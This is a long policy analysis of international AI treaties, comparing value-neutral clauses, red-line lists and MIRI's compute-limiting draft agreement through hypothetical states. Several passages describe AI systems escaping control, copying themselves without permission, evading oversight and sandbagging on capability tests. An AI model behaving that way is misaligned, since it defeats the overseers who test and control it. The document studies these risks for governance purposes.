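Sources also disagree about whether China wants the chips. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) says it does not, while AI Frontiers cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips. Both could be right if the companies want the fastest hardware available but their government would prefer that they buy Chinese chips. The offer would then be worth less to the officials who would have to sign the treaty than the orders suggest.

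The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low. A buyer keeps its chips after a treaty collapses, so a wary seller would deliver them in instalments and stop if inspectors found a violation. The buyer would then worry that deliveries might stop once it had fallen behind in research.

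Even when compensation secures an agreement, it affects which future comes about. Equal access to chips gives Sudria a better chance of building the society that Norland calls tyranny. Under the treaty, Norland does not have to approve of that society, but it has to accept that the society has become more likely. If Norland believes that society must not be allowed, whatever it is offered in return, then offering chips will not secure its agreement, and neither would offering growth.

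### Safety first, ends later

Ord's book *The Precipice*, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security?*, proposes three phases in order: reaching existential security, the long reflection and achieving our potential. Existential security means "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Even a constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years, so staying secure requires the yearly risk to keep falling.

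In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill describes the long reflection as a stable period, safe from calamity, in which people debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. A clause based on this idea might read: "No Party shall take a step that permanently settles the ends that AI should serve until the Parties have agreed that the risk of catastrophe is low and will stay low, and have deliberated together on those ends."

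Norland and Sudria could both sign this without giving up their ideals. The clause leaves them to decide later when the world is safe enough. Any treaty that postpones the criteria for lifting its limits creates this difficulty. They would also have to decide which steps settle things permanently. Sudria might say that once every citizen commands a powerful AI system, no government will ever get those systems back. Norland might consider it just as permanent for a state to put its police under AI control.

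The clause also has a timing problem. MacAskill notes that the reflection need not take many years, because superintelligent systems could do a huge amount of thinking quickly. If the treaty bans such systems until the reflection is over, people will have to reflect without their help. If the treaty allows them, the parties will have to trust advice from systems built before the parties had agreed what those systems were for.

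### Whether reflection brings values together

The long reflection would solve the treaty's problem most simply if the two governments ended it in agreement, and there is some reason to expect this. Many disagreements that look moral are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia because they predict different consequences. Better AI could settle some of these factual questions and expose mistakes in reasoning. Over the past few centuries, opinion in much of the world has also moved in the same direction on slavery, democracy and the position of women.

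MacAskill helped promote the long reflection, but he and Moorhouse argue against expecting this kind of agreement. They compare moral reflection to walking. People who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, so its present agreement is weak evidence of where more reflection would lead. Some of that agreement comes from pressure. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890, when the church's president reported a revelation and the American government was pressing the church hard. On moral progress, they suggest that liberal values may have spread because of which countries industrialised first and which won the Second World War.

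People may also insist on limits to their reflection. A religious government might consult superintelligent advisers only if they agree never to question its faith, much as politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if there is a moral truth, it may seem so alien that people who learn it will not act on it, and if there is none, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same view. They therefore place more hope in partial agreement followed by trade.

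Their standard is demanding, however. They ask whether most people with power would find the correct moral view and act on it closely enough to achieve most of what the future could offer. Norland and Sudria need to agree on much less. After reflection, they could hold different ideals and still both conclude that, for example, neither should give a machine control of its nuclear weapons.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, go further and treat disagreement as permanent. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own name. Their theory does without the idea that rational people would, under ideal conditions, eventually agree on a single ethics, which they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They compare it with Euclid's axiom about parallel lines,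 which mathematicians can replace and still obtain a consistent geometry. In their view, conventions and institutions such as traffic rules, courts and legislatures hold a society together. A person who loses a lawsuit may obey the judge out of respect for the court, fear of the police, self-interest or habit, without ever coming to share the judge's values.

They point out that many disagreements have survived more education, more information and more time to think. This record cannot show what would happen after a million years of ideal reflection, but it is good evidence about the next few decades, which is the forecast a treaty needs. They propose that several centres of power hold one another in check, with effective ways to monitor and punish violations. This is harder to apply to a treaty because countries have few such ways to monitor and punish one another, and no police force would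 step in if Sudria ignored a ruling.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also expect values to remain divided, but they look for terms that every party could accept. They propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate standards for its particular job, such as the rules of the road for self-driving cars. They favor this approach because such an agreement "avoids a universal account of what consequences are better or worse". They leave open whether a fair agreement is one in which everyone gains compared with a fair starting position, or one that gives each party reasons it could not reasonably reject. Leibo and colleagues ask for less, since they think a society can be stable even if coercion or self-interest keeps some members in line. In Rawls's terms, they could accept a modus vivendi, while the stricter standard of fairness is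 closer to an overlapping consensus.

If no agreement is possible, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers could follow standards that the parties would hypothetically accept. They add that where a system hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own. Neither suggestion helps much with a treaty on superintelligence, because a state that has refused to sign is not bound by what it would have signed under better conditions, and a system that could escape control affects everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is dangerous in such cases, and hope that the parties would at least settle on minimal safety standards. A fair starting position is also hard to identify. For example, the United States and China would have to decide whether to measure their gains from today's chip controls or from equal access to chips.

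### A place from which many futures are reachable

MacAskill defines viatopia as an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", and he leaves open what that future would be like. Viatopia does not depend on everyone reaching the same view. MacAskill compares society's position to that of a teenager who has no career in mind but knows that a good education will help. The long reflection is one version of viatopia. Another could be a world of many communities that have different ways of life and let people leave freely.

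He contrasts the idea with utopianism, which aims at a perfect final society, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. Utopianism has a bad record, since past utopias often look dreadful to later generations. Protopianism gives too little guidance when many huge problems arise at once and someone has to choose between faster cures and slower, safer development.

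A viatopian clause could read: "The Parties shall keep a wide range of good futures open to present and future generations." An annex could list what MacAskill calls societal primary goods, which help a society whatever its goals. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. Norland and Sudria could easily accept these. He also lists conditions for steering well, such as encouraging people to reflect on their values and arranging public debate so that better arguments win. Sudria might hesitate over these conditions because, as Leibo and colleagues observe, communities differ about what makes an argument good, and some defer to sacred texts or to elders.

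MacAskill's exact definition of viatopia, given in a footnote, is harder for opposed parties to share because applying it requires someone to put numbers on the value of whole futures. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* requires similar valuations, since it defines a near-best future as one that achieves at least 90% of the best feasible value.

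Suppose Norland values a future run by citizens at 100 and one run by the state at 0, while Sudria does the reverse. A society with a 60% chance of ending up with citizens in charge and a 40% chance of ending up with the state in charge has an expected value of 60 for Norland and 40 for Sudria. A viatopia needs at least 50, so the society is one only by Norland's standards. Both governments can call the same society a viatopia only if the two chances are exactly equal and there is no risk of catastrophe. With a 2% risk of extinction, an even split gives each of them 49, which is too low for either. If a third country values only some other future, which Norland and Sudria value at 0, the expected value for at least one of the three must be about 33 or less.

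A compromise future would change the result. If both governments gave a divided world 70, a society likely to reach it would meet the definition for both. So the definition works for parties whose values overlap or who can strike good bargains, and those parties can also write a treaty most easily. MacAskill offers a looser version for people who reject such numbers. It requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of a terrible one. Sudria's cabinet, which cannot rank its own two futures, would still have to decide whether each counts as near-best.

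### Whether open options are neutral

The sample clause seems to favour no particular future, and MacAskill relates the rejection of utopias to "liberal neutrality", the principle that the state should take no view of the moral good. But a government that is sure of its ends may see little reason to keep alternatives open. A state that believes God has revealed how people should live sees the option of abandoning that way of life as a danger. A government with many sick citizens may object to waiting, since people who die during the delay lose all their options.

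A treaty also cannot keep every option open. Sudria could not carry out its common plan if each citizen had a powerful AI system, and reserving such systems for public institutions would rule out Norland's society of independent citizens. Counting the options does not help, because somebody must first decide which differences between futures matter. MacAskill's list also includes enough stability to prevent people from easily overturning viatopian structures, so his society would keep most choices open by making it hard for people to end that society.

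Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* lists more specific measures for keeping options open, including explicitly temporary commitments and slowing the intelligence explosion, the rapid advance that could follow once AI systems improve AI. An expiry date is easier to apply than a duty to preserve good futures, but it is also not neutral, because it favours whichever party expects to be stronger when the date arrives.

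A government can still support keeping options open for selfish reasons. Suppose Norland values its own future at 100, Sudria's at 0 and an undecided world at 60. It should prefer the undecided world unless it thinks it has more than a 60% chance of winning a race. If Sudria reasons the same way and both governments put their chances at 50%, both will sign an agreement to keep options open. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, neither will sign, although they cannot both be right. Even after they sign, a technical breakthrough could raise one government's chances above 60% and give it a reason to leave.

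## Proposals to name only the outcomes everyone rejects

Norland and Sudria might fear the same disasters even if they never find a direction they both want. In a statement reproduced in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, director of the French Center for AI Safety, argued that governments still divided over how to use AI should at least settle which things it "must never do". A treaty that followed his advice would be a minimal text. The worked model gives the idea some support, since all three pairs that Norland and Sudria ranked the same way included loss of control.

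### One danger, two, four or six

The proposal by Judit Bayer, who teaches media law and international law in Budapest, would leave the most out of an agreement. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) places governments on two scales, one from liberal to illiberal and the other from serving corporations to serving society. Hardly any terms would suit every government on both scales, so Bayer proposes starting at "level zero", with a treaty that omits any value some states hold less firmly than others, including human rights. Its one goal would be to stop an autonomous AI system from getting out of control and destroying civilisation or a large part of it. Bayer compares this danger to an alien invasion, which might lead governments to set aside their feuds.

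She has two more reasons to expect agreement. Standards bodies such as the IEEE, an association of engineers, do not discuss values, and she thinks they cooperate better as a result. The danger also seems distant, so governments would feel that they were giving up little. But this second reason weakens as AI improves. By the time the danger looks close, the systems may be very valuable to armies and companies, and governments would have to give up more to compromise.

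Bayer concedes that even this goal contains value judgments. It rests on the view that human life has intrinsic value, and it conflicts with the interests of a company that would accept a small risk of extinction for a likely profit. More values would enter through the Global AI Treaty Organisation, which she wants to create. Its contracts with companies that connect the most capable AI models to other software would set out "basic ethical standards", which governments could veto. The treaty could leave out human rights, but Norland could demand them again when the organisation drafted its standards, and Sudria could block them.

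*The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report from the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, has a longer list. It proposes a global compact on four extreme risks: offensive cyber capabilities, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. The think tank expects agreement because it finds the same four concerns, under different names, in the laws and policies of very different countries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has nearly the same list, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), but a Chinese framework divides risks into those inherent in AI and those that come from its applications.

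The compact commits its signatories to slightly more than Bayer's treaty does, because its first principle makes the protection of humanity and human dignity the primary objective. A court could use "dignity" to interpret the rest of the text. The list of risks also varies in length. *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the launch announcement by ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that co-hosted the event, first gives the four risks but then describes safeguards against only "two ultimate dangers", weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

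Segerie's campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The organisers call these lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". They give examples, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but do not endorse any particular line.

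The campaign's organisers say that the same six areas of risk came up independently in each of six workshops across five countries. That is a hopeful sign, but the campaign convened every workshop, and people who attend a workshop on red lines probably already want some. The organisers mention representatives from the EU and seven countries, but none from the United States or China.

| Source | Dangers listed |
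|---|---|
| Bayer | Autonomous AI that escapes control |
| ICT4Peace's announcement | Weapons of mass destruction; irreversible loss of control |
| Strategic Foresight Group | Offensive cyber capabilities; biological and chemical weapons; large-scale manipulation; irreversible loss of control |
| Red Lines workshops | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; children's safety |

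Loss of control is the only danger on all four lists. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, calls it the most debated of the four risks and the hardest to define.

### Forbidden acts

An older proposal would list forbidden acts instead of disasters. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) wanted AI systems to respect negative human rights, which protect people from harmful interference. Positive rights, which entitle people to something such as an education, would remain the state's responsibility. Bajgar and Horenovsky would begin with rights that already have wide support, such as the right to life and the protection of property. They cite a review of 84 published lists of AI principles, of which 60 included avoiding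 harm and 47 included privacy.

A convention would describe the rights, and adjudicators would decide what they meant in each case. Under this proposal, an AI system's behaviour respects human rights if and only if the adjudicators would judge that it does. Developers would train their systems to predict those judgments and to discard any plan the adjudicators would condemn. Actual cases would be rare, but they would supply the right answers for training.

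Restricting the list to negative rights still leaves disputes. The Universal Declaration includes a right to own property, but the negotiators who turned it into the two covenants of 1966 could not agree on property and left it out of both. Under a right to life, a court that permits self-driving cars must decide how small their chance of killing a pedestrian has to be. Bajgar and Horenovsky also set aside military uses, where governments would find it hardest to accept a foreign judge.

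### What American and Chinese documents have in common

All these proposals assume that rival governments already reject the same things. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) checked this for the two leading AI powers. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, including laws, standards, party decisions and company papers. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two of them then rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their differences by discussion.

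| Overlap | Risks | Policies (selection) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Bias; lack of robustness; systems nobody can explain; weak cybersecurity; dangerous capabilities | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; licensing or registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; controls on inputs such as computing power; liability |

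The Chinese and American documents overlap, but their strong agreement is on ordinary product quality. Apart from lethal autonomous weapons and children's safety, the dangers on the minimal lists fall under "dangerous capabilities", where the overlap was only moderate and varied widely by danger. It was fairly strong for chemical and biological weapons, but the two sides understood even that problem differently. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals as illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, while American officials asked how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A Chinese standards committee mentioned such weapons in a 2024 draft but removed the mention from a later one. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese documents, and much more in the American ones, about systems that copy themselves or evade human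 oversight.

They found little Chinese recognition of persuasion as a dangerous capability, although China has long regulated algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. States might therefore find it easy to sign an agreement against "mass manipulation" while meaning opposite things by it. According to ICT4Peace's summary, the Strategic Foresight Group's version of this risk includes harm to democratic processes. Norland could apply that to a state that floods its own citizens with flattering news, while Sudria could apply it to foreign activists who use AI to organise protests against its government.

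President Trump has since rescinded the Biden executive order that supplied much of the American evidence, while newer Chinese frameworks have moved closer to the American concerns. GCSP reports that the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia, a Chinese AI safety organisation, now require developers to test for extreme-risk capabilities before release. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not show how governments apply their policies, and that common ground does not show where talks would be most useful. They also did not formally measure how consistently different researchers would label the same passage.

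A larger problem is that a document can show that a government worries about a danger, but not what it would give up to avoid it. Governments may also reject a danger only when somebody else controls it. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Both governments can agree to that and go on building AI tools to attack each other's networks. So offensive cyber capabilities belong on a list of outcomes everyone rejects if the clause concerns criminals, but probably not if it concerns the signatories' own armed forces.

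### A ban that applies too late

A ban on an outcome may do little, even when everyone rejects that outcome. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, the corporate lawyer Katalina Hernández (2025) objects to proposals that ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly anything a person can, by defining it as whatever could lead to human extinction. Hernández points out that nobody can prove a violation of such a ban until the harm has occurred, and after extinction there would be no court to hear the case. Hernández argues that the law has to prohibit the precursors, meaning the features of a system that make the disaster possible.

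Under the EU's data protection law, a regulator can already fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data. Under American export controls, a company that supplies restricted software without a licence commits an offence whatever it intended. Hernández wants the same strict liability for dangerous precursors in AI. A vague line would also encourage companies to go as close to it as possible, much as multinationals arrange their taxes to stay just within the law. She thinks society can tolerate a court that confuses murder with manslaughter, but not an AI ban that companies avoid 80% of the time.

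Her argument is slightly too strong. A duty to prevent extinction can require a government to act long before anyone dies, for instance by inspecting laboratories. But the other parties can enforce little under international law in the meantime. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns of a serious risk, but that the state can be responsible for breaching it only if genocide takes place. If a court read an AI treaty the same way, Norland could complain about Sudria's recklessness only after a catastrophe.

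Hernández takes the nuclear field as her model. Inspectors work with quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and exporters watch for missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. She calls these treaty thresholds, a little loosely, since the first two are benchmarks for planning inspections and the missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement among exporting states. Her main point still stands, because officials can use these numbers to act before anyone has used a bomb, without settling what a good world would look like.

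Inspectors can use the physics of a chain reaction to estimate roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but they have no comparable theory for estimating how capable an AI system must be before it can escape control. Hernández suggests possible precursors, such as the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale or deceive people systematically, but only as illustrations. If experts do not define the precursors, she expects policymakers to choose something easy to measure, most likely training compute, and companies to find ways around it.

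A treaty could still name an outcome in its statement of purpose and list the precursors to that outcome in its articles. If developers found a dangerous method that the drafters had not foreseen, an interpreter could use the purpose to decide whether an open-ended phrase in an article covered it.

### Choosing the threshold

The Strategic Foresight Group already follows the approach that Hernández expects. Its president, Sundeep Waslekar, proposes a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations for deciding which systems need special scrutiny. GCSP combines this threshold with capabilities "well beyond the prior state of the art". GCSP supports the range by citing South Korea's AI law, a Chinese standards framework and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress, all of which use or consider a figure near the lower end. The compact would add tests before release and a register of dangerous incidents.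 A minimal text therefore needs outcome-neutral provisions to work.

Choosing a figure within the band from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ is a political decision as well as a technical one, because the upper end is ten times the lower. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, developers limited to the lower end would need about three years and four months to reach what the upper end allows today. A government that fears loss of control would choose 10²⁶, while one that fears falling behind would choose 10²⁷ or ask for more.

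The right compute threshold also depends on the danger. The Biden order required developers to report general models above 10²⁶ operations, but it set the limit for models trained on biological sequences at 10²³, a thousand times lower. A treaty that used only the general band would miss biological models below it, even though biological weapons are among the four risks. The capability condition also has a gap because it compares a model with earlier ones. Once one dangerous model exists, the next could be just as dangerous without being well beyond the state of the art.

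Capability tests are closer to what governments fear. Suppose evaluators test whether a system can copy itself to another computer without permission, and it fails all 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the evaluators can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 14%. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need about 300 failures in a row. Somebody has to decide how many attempts are enough, and whether the developer must prove the system safe or the inspector must prove it dangerous. The system may also perform badly on purpose. ICT4Peace lists this behaviour, called "sandbagging", among the warning signs that researchers have already seen in tests.

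Even with a perfect test, someone would have to decide how much risk to accept. If both governments agreed that releasing a system that passes the copying test carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, Norland would still forbid the release and Sudria would allow it, as in the worked model. A minimal text leaves this decision to whoever sets the pass mark. If both governments must approve the pass mark, the ban can't be applied until they agree on it.

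### The same words for different systems

Suppose the two governments now sign this clause: "No Party shall permit an AI system over which humans have irreversibly lost control." In Norland, forty million citizens each own a powerful AI agent that obeys only its owner, and no office can switch off all the agents at once. In Sudria, a single planning system runs the electricity grid and the hospitals. The ministry can shut it down, but doing so would leave the country without power for weeks.

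| Question | Norland's answer | Sudria's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Have humans lost control of Norland's agents? | No, because every agent obeys a person | Yes, because society cannot stop them |
| Have humans lost control of Sudria's planning system? | Yes, because nobody could afford to switch it off | No, because the ministry gives the orders |

Engineers from the two countries could inspect both systems together, agree on every technical detail and still give the same four answers. The governments disagree about what "humans" refers to in the clause, and about whether control still counts if nobody could realistically use it. Each government also has an interest in reading the clause to cover the other's system.

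Control also comes in degrees. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study for the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines them. A system that copies itself to a rented server for an hour before engineers delete it has in some sense escaped, though not irreversibly. One government might report this as a loss of control and the other as a software fault. If both kept a register of incidents, the government that classified them more cautiously would appear to have the more dangerous laboratories.

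Negotiators could try to write a more exact clause. One of the example red lines forbids systems that people cannot terminate immediately once "meaningful human control" is lost. To make that testable, a treaty might require every copy of a system to stop within ten minutes of an order from a designated state office, which an inspector could easily check. But this clause would let each state shut down every citizen's agent, which Norland exists to prevent. If the treaty instead let only the owner give the order, Norland's agents would comply, and Sudria would have to accept a technology that it considers out of control. Any precise version must say whose order counts, which is much of what the two governments disagree about.

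Negotiators could let each country name its own authority and apply the clause strictly only to systems that act across borders. Both governments would condemn a system that spread to foreign computers and ignored its owner, its developer and every state. They therefore agree on part of what the phrase means, and a treaty that covered only that part might still prevent the worst case. But it would leave each government free to build a system that the other regards as an early stage of the same disaster.

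### Dangers missing from the lists

A short list can also leave out what a government fears most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds. The experts came from industry, universities, government and civil society, according to MIT Sloan. Of the five risks they expected to cause the most severe harm by 2030, the longer lists at least partly cover three: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. None of the lists in the first table includes the other two, competition between developers and the centralisation of power.

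The survey measured how severe the experts thought each harm would be, while the minimal lists try to identify harms that every state rejects. Some severe harms may not meet that test. A government that expects to hold the power may regard centralised power as a success, and the common ranking would then omit the pair "power concentrated" and "power shared". This omission favours the strong and may even make the harm worse, since a treaty that allowed only a few licensed laboratories to build the most capable systems would give those laboratories a great deal of power.

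Unequal access is missing for a similar reason. Imagine that Westmark, the third country in the earlier voting example, has no advanced chips and buys its AI services from Norland. It fears extinction as much as any other country, but also fears that Norland will raise prices or cut off the service. GCSP observes that India and many countries in the Global South care especially about who can use frontier models and on what conditions. Bayer leaves out risks to jobs and freedoms because governments would solve them differently. Westmark may see the treaty as an agreement to preserve the current order, in which Norland is ahead.

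Bayer replies that once the organisation exists, its members can add optional protocols with other social or technical goals, much as the UN took on new tasks after its foundation. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, describes a protocol on extreme risks that a core group of states could adopt first and that would eventually apply to every country. Westmark also has a reason to accept the short version now. If it insists on a complete list, there may be no treaty, and its people would die in the shared catastrophe along with everyone else's.

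But an optional protocol binds only the states that join it, and Norland has little reason to join one that requires it to share its models. Westmark's bargaining power is greatest while the others still need its signature. The Strategic Foresight Group suggests that countries without frontier laboratories could keep some of that power afterwards, because they control markets, public contracts and minerals that the laboratories need. A large importer could refuse to buy systems that fail its safety requirements, and several importers acting together could demand better terms. A small country that depends on Norland for its hospital software would struggle to keep refusing. Such a country might do better to demand an access clause before signing, but then the text would no longer be minimal, and Norland could reject it.

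## A draft that limits computing power and research: MIRI's agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The agreement relies mostly on counting chips, which inspectors can do even if their governments never agree on what "human control" means. The paper starts from a claim in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. The agreement's fifteen articles would stop developers from making general AI more capable but let people keep using existing systems.

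The preamble expresses alarm at the prospect of everyone's death. It doesn't mention democracy, liberty or a common plan, so Norland and Sudria could both sign it. The parties do make a forecast in it, saying they are convinced that these measures will make human extinction less likely.

### The limits

Under Article I, no party may develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to, and each must prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce superintelligence, so the article also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, which is Hernández's objection to bans defined by outcome. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is therefore presumed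 to be trying to build superintelligence.

| Training operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ in further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025. The Strategic Foresight Group's band for special scrutiny starts at a hundred times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so they limit operations and leave a wide margin. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example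 international AI agreement* adds that algorithms will improve before any agreement takes effect, and that current models are already very capable.

Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small laboratory could reach the threshold for monitoring but not easily the ceiling. Each party would register its large clusters with a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, which is feasible because very few companies can make the most advanced parts.

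A compute limit alone would not hold for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, developers who stayed under 10²⁴ operations could in about four years and two months match what takes 10²⁶ today. Article VIII therefore restricts research into more efficient training of general AI, training spread across many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, which means they monitor it, or prohibited, which means nobody may fund, teach or publish it. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

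### States that refuse to join

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Other states could join and use AI chips under supervision. A state that stayed outside could not buy chips or chip-making machines from members. If members had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, Article XII would let them respond, normally starting with sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members could not treat this as aggression.

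In a post about states outside the agreement, MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The legal basis is less secure than these comparisons suggest. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a state training a model at home has not attacked anyone. If the state never signed the agreement, it also hasn't promised to stop.

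Members could leave with twelve months' notice, but they would first have to hand over or disable their large clusters, and they would remain subject to Article XII afterwards. Finke recommended four months' notice because a state outside the treaty might overtake the members while they waited to leave. The MIRI draft relies instead on stopping such a state.

### What an inspector could check

| Duty | What the inspector examines | What somebody still has to judge |
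|---|---|---|
| Keep large clusters in declared facilities | Number and type of chips | Nothing, once the limit is set |
| Stay below 10²⁴ operations | Records of chip use | Nothing, once the limit is set |
| Give notice before moving chips | Dates and serial numbers | Nothing |
| Use only approved methods in monitored training | Code, compared with a list | Which methods belong on the list |
| Pause training that reveals "worrisome" capabilities | Test results | What is worrisome |
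| Do no prohibited research | Papers, projects, interviews | Whether a result would materially advance AI toward superintelligence |
| Use force only if necessary and proportionate | Evidence about the target | How much harm the danger justifies |

Inspectors from Norland and Sudria could carry out the first three checks together and get the same numbers, whatever each thought of the other's society. The next three also depend on forecasts about AI and how much risk to accept. The last requires someone to weigh the lives of people near a data centre against a chance of extinction.

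The exemptions leave the most room for members to act on their own views of which outcomes are good. The head of the Coalition Technical Body could permit training above the ceiling for medicine, self-driving vehicles and other activities "deemed safe", but any member of the Executive Council could veto the decision. Suppose Norland and Sudria both sit on the Council, and Sudria asks to train a large system that schedules the work of all its hospitals. An interpreter would probably rely on the preamble to read "safe" as safe from extinction, and the system might well qualify. But the article does not require a member to justify a veto, so Norland could block the system because it looks like the beginning of the common plan.

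The draft also permits some uses of AI that many people would consider dangerous. A state could keep using existing models to read its citizens' messages, or train a small specialised model to recognise their faces. Neither would bring superintelligence closer. The limits are therefore neutral between a free society and a police state, as long as both comply with them.

### The price of a delay

The word "premature" in the title implies that building superintelligence might be acceptable later. The agreement has unlimited duration, but Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last only until developers can proceed safely, which could take decades, and the last stage of their plan is the safe introduction of superintelligence. They suggest conditions for ending the limits but leave the decision to the Executive Council. A government that would never want even an obedient superintelligence could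 sign the same text as one that hopes to have superintelligence in ten years, even though they would disagree about whether the delay was good or bad.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks. It would forgo beneficial AI, create some routes to authoritarian rule, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and hurt companies and financial markets. They think racing towards superintelligence is worse. Other governments could accept this list as accurate and still weigh the items very differently.

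Westmark has few AI companies and would lose little when share prices fell. But if many of its people have diseases that better AI might cure, each year of delay could harm them. The exemption for medical AI would help only if the cures did not require the general systems that the agreement prohibits. Norland has good hospitals and its pension funds hold many AI shares, so it would lose more from the fall in share prices and less from the delay in cures.

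Norland and Sudria might even disagree about which items are drawbacks. Norland would resent a rule putting every large cluster under official supervision, even though private owners could keep their chips, while Sudria might see the rule as an advantage. Norland would also worry far more than Sudria about officials tracking researchers and deciding what they may publish. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend narrow powers, transparency and checks by several countries.

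In the worked model, all of this changes S, the value of a freeze. If Norland's ministers decided that the loss of privacy and free research reduced S from 50 points to 30, they would accept a 7% risk of catastrophe instead of 5%, even if their views about AI and how bad extinction is stayed the same.

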